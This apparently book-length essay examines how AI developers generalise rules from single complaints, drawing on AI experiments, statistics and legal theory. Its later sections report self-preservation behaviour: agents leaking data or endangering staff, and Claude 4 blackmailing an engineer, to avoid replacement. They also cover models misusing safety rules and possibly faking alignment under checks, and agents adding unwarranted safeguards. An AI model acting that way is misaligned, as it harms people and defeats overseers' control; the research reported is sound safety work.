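| Filtering the training data | Models trained on the filtered data | Finished models, and any odd words that staff had not noticed |

The instruction, which Willison quoted on 28 April 2026, bans talk of six named creatures, from goblins to pigeons, and of all other animals and creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. This is much broader than anything people had complained about. A programmer who asks for a lively explanation of a search algorithm may no longer get one about ants. The ban also applies only to Codex. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that LMArena, a site where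 people compare models, had no such instruction and saw GPT-5.5 use more of these words. OpenAI also published a command for starting Codex without the ban.

Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March reduced goblin references in GPT-5.4, but it also took the personality away from everyone who liked it for other reasons. GPT-5.5 never had Nerdy, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did because OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause.

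Removing the reward affects every conversation with later models but forbids nothing, so a model can still mention a goblin when someone asks about folklore. This fix therefore matches the diagnosis best, although it would have done little for people using GPT-5.5 that week.

Filtering depends on a list of words, and the list can be wrong. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter for all animals would have removed good answers about frogs. To the extent that OpenAI avoided this, it did so by checking how the model used each word, information it could not have got from the original complaints about overfamiliarity.

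### Lessons from bad luck

People diagnosing a failure can easily overlook chance because they tend to look for a cause. Psychologists have long known about outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result even when the result was due to luck. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether AI models pass on a similar mistake through the notes they write for themselves.

Some AI agents write a lesson after each run and read it before the next. Nakayashiki created 256 artificial scenarios, each with a recurring task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. In each scenario, one tool was clearly more reliable, based on a log of between 180 and 365 past runs of each tool. In one scenario, the better tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the worse one in 196.

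In the main test, a scripted agent sensibly chose the better tool, which then failed because of a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. In the scenario above, one more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.7 to 84.4 per cent, so there was no good reason to switch.

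Across 11 models, fresh sessions given the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for those given an irrelevant note instead. Both groups had the same log and knew about the same failure, so the lesson made their choices worse without giving them any new evidence about the tools.

The average hides large differences. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1 per cent of the time after reading its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the scenarios where the log stated that failures were independent one-off events. It was about 18 points in the other half, but there a reader could reasonably suspect that the tool had developed a fault, so only the 4-point effect clearly reflects a mistake.

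Some of the lessons were sensible in themselves. One from Qwen advised trying the other backup tool if the first one failed during a run, but the next session used the other tool from the start, before anything had failed in that run. This combines two of the six diagnoses, because a chance failure produced a rule and the model then misapplied it. After one failure, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that about one run in eight would fail anyway and advised keeping the same tool.

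Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Under the original instructions, the model had to work out why a failed run had failed and how to prevent it. Adding a note to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the rate of bad choices from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. Using the same neutral instructions after successes and failures, with an option to say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1 per cent. But none of the failures in the study reflected a real change in a tool, so the second change to the instructions might also discourage lessons that an agent needs.

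In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed five models records of a simple board game in which every move was legal and labelled as legal, and let the models choose which safeguards to add. One safeguard blocked violations of a "special rule" that did not exist. When the games had no noticeable pattern, the models added it in 0 of 60 runs. When a few games happened to repeat a square, they added it in 15 of 60 and cited legal moves as violations. One model accounted for 11 of the 15. The instructions had described the games as failing, and when Wang and colleagues asked only for safeguards that the games warranted, the number fell to 0.

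These experiments tested AI models on artificial tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often human staff make the same mistake. Still, the question "What rule would have prevented this?" on a review form similarly assumes that a rule was needed, and adding "no change" as an answer has no downside.

### Listing explanations before writing a repair

The staff came up with five rules before anyone had asked why the model gave the tenant a hotline. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RESKILL*, designed a procedure that makes an AI model do these things in the opposite order. Their agents carry out text-based tasks with the help of a file of written skills, and after a failure the model edits the file. In one task an agent had to cool a mug and put it on a coffee machine. It cooled an egg instead, and kept examining the mug without picking it up. The repair then goes as follows:

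1. The model lists possible explanations, with evidence for each, and its instructions forbid it to propose a repair at this stage. Here it suggested that the agent had chosen the wrong object and that it had never picked up the mug. Each explanation starts with a weight of 0.5.
2. The model writes several possible edits and marks which explanations each one addresses.
3. The procedure adds up the weights for each edit and picks the highest total. Telling the agent to pick up the mug before cooling it addresses both explanations, so it scores 1.
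4. The agent tries the task again. If it still fails, the model revises its list, and any new explanations share the weight that the failed edit had covered.

Deng and colleagues compared this with asking for an edit straight away, using three small models on household and crafting tasks. Their procedure raised the final success rate by 3.7 percentage points on average. A simpler version, which listed explanations and then wrote one edit, gained only about 0.4 points over the direct method, and did slightly worse on the household tasks with all three models. So listing explanations achieves little unless the procedure goes on to use the list, for example by comparing several repairs against it and revising it when a repair fails.

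The gain was also uneven. One model gained 11.9 points on the crafting tasks, while the other five combinations of model and task gained 2.1 points on average. When the record of a failure pointed to a single correction, editing straight away often worked as well as diagnosing first. Each retest repeated the task that had failed, so an edit that suited only that task would still have passed. The experiment supports diagnosing a failure before repairing it, but it can't show that the resulting rules have the right scope.

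In the tenant's case, the staff's list might include the old rule about emotional topics, raters who reward hotlines, and a product feature that adds hotlines automatically. Rule C addresses only the first. If the staff noticed this before settling on rule C, they would at least know what else to check.

### When a rule can't wait

OpenAI first noticed the goblins in November and explained them at the end of April. In an urgent case, such as a model telling people to mix dangerous chemicals, a developer can't reasonably wait that long and needs a rule before it knows the cause.

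This is a good objection to diagnosing every failure first, but it supports only a temporary rule. A rule needed for a week can be cruder than one needed for years, because it has less time to cause mistakes. A system prompt is a natural place for a temporary rule, since a line there is easy to remove. The Codex instruction worked this way, making the goblins less of a nuisance while OpenAI dealt with the training of later models.

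Rules written quickly often need correcting. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, the model searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme. Willison records that xAI then told the model to distrust outside sources about Grok's identity and avoid searching in such cases. The company later added the words "even when asked" to the instruction.

A temporary rule also makes it harder to tell whether the underlying habit has gone. With the ban in place, conversations in Codex no longer show how often GPT-5.5 would mention goblins without it, so checking requires testing the model with the ban removed.

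The rule does greater harm when nobody removes it. Wang and colleagues also ran their experiment in repeated rounds. The process could add safeguards but not delete them, and it accepted any addition that did not worsen the score. The useless safeguard was present in 1 of 60 trials after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. Removing it would not have improved the score, which measured only whether failures had stopped. When the process accepted a safeguard only if it stopped a confirmed failure, it never added the useless one and added the two useful ones every time.

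Developers have found a similar build-up in their own instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advised programmers to review what they had written for earlier models. A Korean summary, *OpenAI Codex 팀이 권하는 GPT-6 Astra 전환 준비* (2026), explains that a one-line ban can stay in a project long after the model that made it necessary is no longer in use. Each ban is short, but the model has to read all of them with every request, and some begin to conflict.

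Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80 per cent of the system prompt for Claude Code, its coding tool, for its newer models. According to ITmedia's *「君のCLAUDE.mdはもう盛り過ぎ」 Claude 5世代で“通用しなくなった”コンテキストの6つの常識*, Anthropic had added many of the restrictions to prevent disasters such as deleted files. Some requests included instructions both to leave documentation where appropriate and not to add comments. Removing the text caused no measurable loss on Anthropic's internal coding tests. That is good evidence that the restrictions weren't helping the model write code, but weaker evidence that they weren't preventing disasters, because a coding test could easily miss a rare deletion.

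An old rule can also become more harmful when the model improves. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra全量开放！* reports OpenAI's warning that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to written instructions than earlier models. Its example is a rule that all plans need approval. Older models ignored the rule and carried on, but Astra stops to ask who should approve the plan.

A developer can limit these drawbacks by recording, with each temporary rule, the failure that prompted it, the model involved and a review date. In the tenant's case, the staff could tell the model today to write any requested note before offering support, then take up to a month to find out why it mentioned the hotline. If the old rule about emotional topics was the cause, they should amend that rule and then test whether the model still needs the temporary one.

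## What writers use to choose the scope

To turn the tenant's complaint into a rule, the staff need some basis beyond the complaint itself for preferring some rules to others. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that every learner, whether a person or a program, needs such a basis.

A program can learn a category from examples labelled as inside or outside it. But if the program can represent every possible category, and rejects one only when an example contradicts it, it can't use those labels to classify a new item. For every remaining category that includes the item, there is another that is identical except that it leaves the item out, so equal numbers of categories include and exclude it. The two billion rules for the tenant's message produced the same tie. More examples would not break it, because each one removes equal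 numbers from both groups.

Mitchell used the word "bias" for any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their fit with the examples. He didn't mean it as a criticism, because a learner can't learn without such bias. Useful biases include knowledge of where the examples came from, a preference for simplicity, and factual knowledge of the subject. The staff can use all of these to choose between rules A and E, but these biases may not all lead to the same rule.

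### How the complaint reached the staff

The way an example reaches a learner can affect what the learner should conclude from it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

P(rule | complaint) = P(complaint | rule) × P(rule) ÷ P(complaint)

The right rule is the one the staff would endorse if they could consider every conversation. The prior, P(rule), is how probable it seemed before the complaint that a given rule was the right one. The likelihood, P(complaint | rule), is how probable this complaint would be if that rule were right. The result is the posterior, P(rule | complaint), which is the probability that the rule is right given the complaint. P(complaint) is the same for every rule, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

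Suppose the staff are considering three rules that all cover the tenant's message, and think each is equally likely to be right. Out of a million conversations, the narrow rule covers 1,000, the medium rule 10,000 and the broad rule 100,000. Suppose also that the tenant's conversation is a random draw from those the right rule covers. The chance of drawing it was then 1 in 1,000 if the narrow rule is right, and 1 in 100,000 if the broad rule is right.

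| Rule | Conversations covered | Prior | Chance of drawing the tenant's conversation | Posterior after a random draw from the covered cases | Posterior without such a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 in 1,000 | 0.33 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Medium | 1 in 100 | 0.33 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Broad | 1 in 10 | 0.33 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The three chances are in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1, so the posteriors are 100/111, 10/111 and 1/111. Psychologists call this the size principle. When several hypotheses fit an example equally well, the one that covers the fewest cases gets the most support, because the example was most likely under that hypothesis.

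The effect grows quickly with more examples. If a second randomly drawn conversation also fell under all three rules, the narrow rule's probability would rise to about 0.99. But if it fell under every rule except the narrow one, the narrow rule would be eliminated and the medium rule's probability would be about 0.99.

People seem to reason in roughly this way when they learn words. Someone who hears a new word applied to three Dalmatians tends to think it means "Dalmatian", whereas someone who hears it applied to only one is readier to use it for other dogs. If the word meant "dog", three Dalmatians in a row would be an odd coincidence. In experiments, children and adults drew the narrower conclusion when a teacher who knew the word had picked the examples, but not when they had picked the examples themselves. This makes sense because their own choices were not evidence of how widely the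 word applies.

The last column of the table applies if the tenant's conversation reached the staff for reasons unrelated to the size of the right rule, and happened to fall under that rule. The likelihood is then the same for all three rules, so the posteriors equal the priors and the choice of scope depends entirely on prior judgment.

This seems much closer to how complaints work. The tenant wanted a note, got a hotline and was annoyed enough to write back. They weren't choosing an example to illustrate a rule, as a teacher would, and they would have written back however many other conversations the right rule covers. So the staff have no grounds for using the figure of 0.90. Using it would be an easy mistake, because the size principle looks like a mathematical proof that the narrowest rule is the safest.

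The staff did not receive a large number of complaints, which is some evidence against the broad rule. If the right rule covered one conversation in ten and the model broke it every time, they would have received many. But it is hard to know how strong this evidence is, because many users never complain about a failure, and those who do may be unusual.

Reviewers could get better evidence by reading 1,000 conversations chosen at random. Assuming the model broke the right rule wherever it applied, they should find about one failure if the narrow rule is right, about ten if the medium rule is, and about 100 if the broad rule is. Even a rough count would tell the three rules apart. But the reviewers would have to decide whether each reply was a failure, which would still depend on their own judgment about when a hotline belongs in a conversation.

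The size principle does suit examples that staff choose on purpose, such as those that illustrate a rule in a spec. A reader may reasonably assume that such examples fairly represent what the rule covers. If all 20 examples feature a bereaved pet owner, the reader has good reason to think the rule is about pets.

### The shortest rule that does the job

Simplicity is another reason to prefer one rule to another. Minimum description length, a principle that dates from the 1970s, turns it into something a computer can measure. Imagine that a staff member has to send a colleague the verdicts on several hundred conversations. They could send every verdict separately, or they could send a rule and a list of the conversations where it gives the wrong answer. The principle is to choose the rule that makes the whole message shortest:

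total length = length of the rules + length of the data, given the rules

The best scope is usually somewhere between a separate rule for each conversation, which would leave no exceptions but take up pages, and a single vague rule, which is short but leaves a long list of exceptions. Finding that balance depends on having enough verdicts to reveal the exceptions.

With one verdict there are no exceptions to list, so simplicity always favours the shortest rule that fits. Rule A has 15 words, rule C has ten, and rule E, "Respond to what the person needs", has six. The list of five features gives a similar result, because each required feature makes a condition longer. The shortest condition requires no features and so applies in every conversation. After a single complaint, then, simplicity favours the broadest rule and the size principle, if it applied, would favour the narrowest, but neither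 preference comes from the tenant's complaint.

A rule's length also depends on the vocabulary used to write it, as in the earlier example of the artificial word "matched". Comparing rules by length therefore requires fixing the vocabulary first.

### Choosing rules from many failures

In *RIMRULE*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied minimum description length to a large set of failures from AI agents that answer questions by calling software tools. In one example, an agent had to find the first name of Viacheslav I of Kiev's maternal grandfather. It queried a tool for the maternal grandfather directly, and the tool reported that there was no data. A model then compared this attempt with a correct one and proposed a rule to work through the intermediate relatives one at a time whenever a question involves a specific family relationship.

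This failure leaves the scope of the rule as open as the tenant's did. A rule about maternal grandfathers would also have prevented it, as would a rule about every question that takes several steps. The system chooses rules as follows:

1. A model writes rules for each failure separately. Its instructions forbid it to mention anything specific to that question or tool. The system keeps a rule only if it improves the agent's performance on the question that prompted it.
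2. The system translates each rule into entries from a fixed vocabulary, covering the topic, the context, the action, its priority and the type of tool. The length of a rule is the length of this translation, so clever wording can't make it shorter.
3. The system tries deleting each rule, and also tries widening it from one tool to a whole category of tools. It makes the change only if the total description length falls.

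The total has two parts. One is the combined length of the rules, multiplied by a number that sets how much brevity matters. The other depends on how many of the original failures the rules correct. If they correct *k* out of *n*, and *p* is *k*/*n*, this part is:

−[*k* log *p* + (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *p*)]

With 100 failures and logarithms to base 2, correcting 90 gives 46.9 bits and correcting 89 gives 50.0. Deleting a rule needed for one of those 90 corrections therefore adds 3.1 bits, so the system deletes the rule only if doing so reduces the length by more than 3.1 bits.

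The formula's data cost measures how predictable the results are, so it is the same for correcting 10 failures out of 100 as for correcting 90, and it is zero for correcting none. Gao and colleagues recognise that correcting nothing would give the lowest data cost, and they avoid the problem by starting with a set of rules that already works well. But anyone who used the formula for rules that correct fewer than half of their failures would be favouring the rules that correct the fewest.

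They tested the method on two collections of tool-use problems, ToolHop and BFCL. The results for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, were as follows.

| | ToolHop: rules | Accuracy, random test | Accuracy, unseen tools | BFCL: rules | Accuracy, random test | Accuracy, unseen tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 26.5% | 35.1% | 0 | 50.1% | 45.0% |
| Rules as first written | 72 | 27.6% | 42.1% | 151 | 54.8% | 47.6% |
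| After deleting and widening | 67 | 31.1% | 43.1% | 121 | 56.6% | 48.5% |

Rules written from particular failures helped the agent with tools it had not met before, so they applied beyond the mistakes that prompted them. Most of that gain came from writing the rules. Deleting and widening them afterwards added only about one point on unseen tools, which is within the margin of error, though it added 3.5 and 1.8 points on the random tests.

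Gao and colleagues also tried simply asking a model to merge the rules. Compared with the original rules, accuracy on the random tests was about the same on ToolHop (27.5 per cent) and lower on BFCL (52.1 per cent). A model can make a list of rules look tidier without checking which failures the new list still prevents. There is a similar risk when an editor merges several awkward rules in a spec into one elegant principle.

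Llama's rules also helped three other models in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, GPT-4o's accuracy on ToolHop fell from 58.1 to 57.4 per cent, which could easily be noise.

The main weakness for the staff's purposes is that the system chooses among rules by looking only at failures. A rule that spoiled previously correct answers would not be penalised at that stage, although the final tests would pick up some of the damage. Rule D would score well because it would fix the tenant's complaint and any similar ones. The score would not count the harm to the programmer, whose security hole the model would no longer mention. Gao and colleagues warn that learned rules could overgeneralise outside their intended scope.

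### Working out why the reply was wrong

When the system writes its first set of rules, it uses a method called explanation-based learning, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s. The method can produce a general rule from a single example, but it needs a good deal of background knowledge. The learner:

1. uses what it already knows to explain why the example turned out as it did;
2. keeps the details that the explanation uses and drops all the others;
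3. makes the remaining details as general as the explanation allows.

For example, a learner sees a red box resting safely on Fred's table and explains that this is safe because the box is much lighter than the table. The explanation uses the two weights but not the box's colour or the table's owner, so the learner can conclude that other light things will be safe on other heavy tables. They don't need to see more examples first, such as a blue box, because they already know about weight.

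The staff can treat the tenant's complaint in the same way. They know that crisis lines exist to help people in danger. The tenant showed no sign of danger, so giving the number could not help and only delayed the note. This explanation relies on the absence of danger, so the staff can leave out the dog, the tears, the landlord and the two lines, which gives them something close to rule C.

The details a writer keeps in the rule depend on how they explain the failure. The table below lists three explanations and how many of the 32 situations possible with the five features each resulting rule covers. The last column is about a tenant who shows signs of suicidal thinking, has not lost a pet, and asks for a two-line note.

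| Why the reply was wrong | Features it uses | Resulting rule | Situations covered | May the model add a crisis line for the suicidal tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis lines are for people in danger, and this user showed no sign of it | No sign of risk | Suggest professional help only where there are signs of risk | 16 | Yes |
| The user set a length, and the extra advice went over it | Request for writing, length | When a user sets the length of a piece of writing, supply only the writing | 8 | No |
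| Crying after a death is normal, and the reply treated it as an illness | Dead pet, crying | Do not refer people for treatment because of ordinary grief | 8, or more if the rule includes dead relatives | Yes, because the rule doesn't apply |

All three explanations are true of the tenant's conversation, and each would sound sensible. The staff can use explanation-based learning to work out which rule follows from an explanation, but not to decide which of several true explanations identifies the fault that matters. If they choose the one about length, they will get a clear and well-motivated rule that withholds a crisis line from someone who may need it.

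The method does show more precisely what went wrong with the earlier rule about emotional topics. The model should have offered help to the user who prompted that rule because the user was in danger, not because the topic was emotional. But the developer wrote the rule to cover emotional topics and didn't mention danger.

The explanation about danger therefore accounts for both failures, while the explanations about length and grief account only for the tenant's complaint. This is a better argument for rule C than the rule's length or the number of conversations it covers.

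The explanation is still only as good as the staff's background knowledge. If many people in serious danger show no sign of it in their writing, the explanation is too simple and rule C will miss them. In *RIMRULE*, Gao and colleagues compared different ways of merging and retrieving rules, but they did not compare rules written with and without an explanation, so their results don't establish how much explanations help. Experiments on training with reasons address the further question of whether a model in training will keep the same details as the people who wrote its examples.

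### Why the latest case looks typical

The staff's preferences depend partly on what they believe about conversations they haven't read. The complaint in front of them can distort that belief.

Lawyers have argued about a version of this problem. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes praised the common law because its judges settle the dispute first and work out the principle later. On this view, a judge can learn from a real dispute how a rule will work in practice, which speculation can't show. Frederick Schauer replies in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* that a real dispute may mislead more than it informs. A rule governs a range of future cases, so whoever makes it needs an accurate idea of what they will be like, but a judge with one case to decide is likely to think the others will resemble it.

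Schauer bases this on several findings from psychology. People judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so they overestimate the risk of a hurricane if there was one last week. They also stay too close to the first example they consider, even when they have been warned about this. And the striking features of one case affect what they look for in others. Having to settle the case may make these errors worse, because people busy with a task can miss things in plain view, as pilots concentrating on their controls sometimes fail to see another plane.

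One of Schauer's examples is *Kumho Tire v Carmichael*, a 1999 case about which expert witnesses American courts should allow. The expert blamed a tyre's failure on its manufacturer, although the owner had driven on it until it was bald and had it badly repaired more than once. The Supreme Court produced a rule well suited to keeping out bogus experts. According to Schauer, the Court had no serious data on how many later experts would be bogus. He admits that his examples may be unrepresentative, and offers them only as proof that the problem can occur.

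The staff could easily make this mistake with the tenant. After an afternoon discussing someone who was given a crisis line when their dog died, they may feel that such cases are typical of when the model offers one, though they have no figures to support that.

Schauer also argues that this way of making law leads courts to change good rules too often. A rule that gives the right result 99 per cent of the time is usually a good one, but if only the other 1 per cent reaches the courts, judges will think it much worse than it is. He points out that nobody would assess a speed limit by looking only at the drivers who contest their tickets. A developer that learns about its rules from complaints is in a similar position. If a rule works in 99 per cent of a million conversations, it still fails in 10,000, and the users in the other 990,000 have little reason to write in.

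Schauer advises deciding the first case narrowly and waiting for more cases before making a general rule. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Trouble with Cases*, later returned to the argument that particular cases are a poor basis for general policy. Schauer recommends narrow decisions because a mistake in one will do less harm, which is a different reason from the one the size principle gives. When that principle applies, the narrow rule is more likely to be right.

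### Defenders of learning from cases

Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts the central point but thinks traditional legal habits partly correct the problem. A judge who has to follow precedent must first search for it, and will usually find at least one case in which the existing rule worked well. Looking for analogies has a similar effect. In one dispute, a court had to decide whether a cave belonged to the owner of the land above it or to the owner of its entrance. In earlier cases, courts had given minerals to the owner of the land above. Sherwin thinks it is nonsense that the resemblance between caves and minerals could decide the matter by itself. But a judge who has read the mineral cases will write a rule with more situations in mind, and will probably write a narrow one about what lies underground instead of a broad one about property.

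The staff could do the equivalent by looking up why the developer wrote the rule about emotional topics. They would then consider both the tenant and the user who was in danger, and would be less likely to write rule D.

Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, defends courts on different grounds, arguing that legislatures can be worse. Courts see the same problem from several sides. In one case a customer sues a business to get their money back, and in another a business sues a customer to enforce the same kind of contract. Different courts also try different rules, and later judges can choose among them. A legislature tends to look at a problem from one side, and its decision stands until it returns to the subject.

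His main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built on a site where a chemical company had buried thousands of barrels of waste. When the barrels leaked, the public outcry led Congress to pass CERCLA, a law on abandoned waste sites. It made past polluters and present landowners pay for the cleanup, even if they had taken reasonable care. That suited Love Canal, whose only polluter could afford to pay. At many other sites, some of the companies were insolvent, so the rest had to cover their share. The law's cleanup standards made sense where families lived but were wasteful on empty land. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked hazardous waste sixteenth among the country's environmental problems, while the public ranked chemical waste first.

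CERCLA shows that a rule can apply very widely and still overfit in what it demands. Congress gave the whole country a remedy that fitted one neighbourhood. A developer could do something similar by deciding, because of the tenant's complaint, that every reply to a sad user must begin with the practical task. That would be right for the tenant but quite wrong for someone who mentions an errand before saying that they want to die.

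A developer is more like Rachlinski's legislature than his courts, because it can change a rule for all its users at once and no other body is trying out a different version of the same spec. His defence of courts therefore mostly doesn't apply to the developer's staff, although they can copy some of what courts do by looking at complaints from people who wanted more help as well as from people who wanted less.

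The experimental evidence on judges is mixed. Rachlinski describes a study in which Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people whether someone was liable for a defamatory message on an internet bulletin board, which depended partly on whether such a board is like a newspaper. People who had read good things about the defendant's character favoured the defendant and also changed their view of the newspaper comparison. Their sympathy had affected their answer to a general question, as Schauer would expect.

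Klerman et al. gave 61 federal judges realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case, and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions. The judges were deciding a case rather than writing a rule, and an experiment with only 61 judges could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that sympathy may have less influence on experienced people who have time to think.

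Waiting for more cases helps only up to a point because, as Schauer notes, the first case may affect how people see every later one. Someone who has just read about the dead dog will probably notice the unnecessary crisis lines in the next 50 conversations and overlook the useful ones. Before anyone drafts a rule, the staff could ask a colleague who has not seen the complaint to mark where a crisis line was out of place in those conversations.

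## How a stated reason changes what a model learns from the same examples

Suppose the staff settle on rule C and decide to teach it by fine-tuning. They rewrite the reply to the tenant so that it contains one sentence of sympathy and the two-line note, and they train the model on the new version. The corrected reply fits all five rules, just as the complaint did, but training now determines how broadly the model applies the correction, and it produces no written rule that anyone could check.

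Adding examples helps only if they differ in the right ways. Five hundred corrected replies to sad users who were in no danger would fit rule C and a rule never to mention a crisis line equally well. People using explanation-based learning can choose between these rules because they already know what crisis lines are for. In 2026 several research groups tested whether a developer can help a model do the same by telling it why the examples are right.

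### What a hotline may teach a model about itself

According to Anthropic, a narrow rule can also change the model's idea of what kind of assistant it is. Its example uses almost the same rule as the earlier one about emotional topics. A model trained to recommend professional help even when this doesn't serve the user might conclude that it cares more about "covering myself" than about what the person needs.

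This is plausible because self-protection explains suggesting a hotline about as well as concern does. A worried friend might give someone a crisis line number, but so might a company afraid of a lawsuit, and the text that models learn from contains many examples of both. If the model picked up the second motive, the damage could appear in conversations unrelated to grief, such as evasive answers about tax or a refusal to say whether a contract looks fair. The staff could test all 32 variations on the tenant's message without finding this problem.

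Anthropic thinks good judgment combined with a few well-understood rules tends to generalise better than unexplained rules. Its hotline example describes a risk rather than a measured result.

### Two models and the same cheese

Testing whether a stated reason changes what a model learns requires two models that learn from the same examples but receive different reasons. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using examples about cheese.

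A language model normally starts by learning to predict a huge quantity of text, which produces what developers call a base model. It then learns to behave as an assistant, partly from example conversations. Midtraining is an extra stage between the two. In model spec midtraining, the model reads AI-written documents that discuss its spec and the reasons behind it. The experiment went as follows:

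1. Li and colleagues wrote two specs that explained the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec based them on a liking for affordable things, and the other on a liking for American things.
2. They trained one Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about the first spec, and another on documents about the second.
3. They fine-tuned both models on identical conversations about cheese.
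4. They asked both models about other subjects.

The first model consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations generalised less well.

The staff could imagine training two models this way on their 500 corrected replies. One would first be trained on documents explaining that crisis lines are for people in danger, and the other on documents explaining that users who set a length want only the writing. If the cheese result carried over, both models would handle the original message correctly, but only the first would offer the suicidal tenant a crisis line.

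There is a duller explanation of the cheese result. Documents that praise American things might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever it later learns about cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and separated the two effects with a simple subtraction:

extra effect = change due to the documents, with cheese examples − change due to the documents, without cheese examples

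If, for example, the documents raise the share of pro-American answers by 10 percentage points without the cheese examples and by 26 points with them, the extra effect is 16 points. This would suggest that the model used the documents to interpret the examples. Baines and colleagues found a 16-point extra effect for Llama with the American documents, but their estimate with the affordability documents was slightly below zero.

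Across the six models and two specs, six of the twelve extra effects were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Baines and colleagues lacked some of the original data and scoring code and ran each condition only once, so some of the null results may be due to their version of the experiment. Still, a developer who assumed that a model had used the reason it was given would often be wrong.

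### From simple conversations to a company inbox

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious fault, which researchers call agentic misalignment. In their test, an AI agent that handles a company's email discovers that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why an AI that knows little about its situation should not reason that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single questions and answers, with no inbox or tools, so the test was very different from the training.

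| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row shows a comparison method based on an existing technique, deliberative alignment. The documents alone and the fine-tuning alone each worked much less well than the two combined.

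This result has held up better than the cheese result. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, the rate fell from 67 to 3 per cent for Qwen2.5 and from 51 to 11 per cent for Qwen3.

The documents help more when a developer has fewer examples. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000. When examples were few, models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer of them to do equally well. With 80,000 examples, Qwen3 did about as well using the comparison method. Both approaches brought harmful actions close to zero, so a harder test might still have shown a difference. A team that has just received its first complaint has very few examples, which is when the documents help most.

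The order of training may matter too. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that a model normally trains on the documents before it learns to be an assistant. But for the inbox tests, the team started with models that were already assistants. Another commenter worries that a model with a sense of its own identity might read such documents as describing what its trainers want to see, and play along. The rule "behave like this while they are checking" would fit every training example, and a model that had learned it might well pass the inbox test too.

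### Adding reasons or adding subrules

A developer who thinks a bare rule is not enough can explain it or add more detailed rules under it. To compare these options, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third split each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. All three used the same amount of training text.

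For rule C, the second approach might be to explain that crisis lines exist for people in danger, and that someone who is simply sad may feel dismissed if referred to one. The third might be to write a page of specifics, such as that crying over a pet is not a sign of risk but giving away possessions is.

Adding subrules or reasons to the rules reduced harmful actions in the inbox test. Both also reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, the rate was 20 per cent with the rules alone, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

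A model that misused rule C in this way might notice that a suicidal user had made a joke, take that to mean there were no signs of risk, and cite the rule to justify saying nothing. A subrule about jokes would block that one excuse. The reason behind the rule makes any excuse of this kind harder to use, which may be why reasons did better here. But this advantage was found for one kind of bad reasoning in one family of models, which is too little evidence to conclude that reasons are better than subrules in general.

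### Training on cases like the one that failed

Anthropic found the inbox problem in its own Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company first tried training the model on cases like the ones it had failed.

Researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by acting unethically. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not do so. The model's rate of bad behaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, even though every transcript showed the right action in a situation very similar to those in the tests.

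The researchers next changed how the AI in the transcripts explained itself. They gave the model extra instructions while it generated the replies, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about its uncertainty, then removed these instructions before training. The AI still declined to misbehave, but it discussed the ethics of the situation more often, where before it had often ignored the temptation. Training on these replies reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

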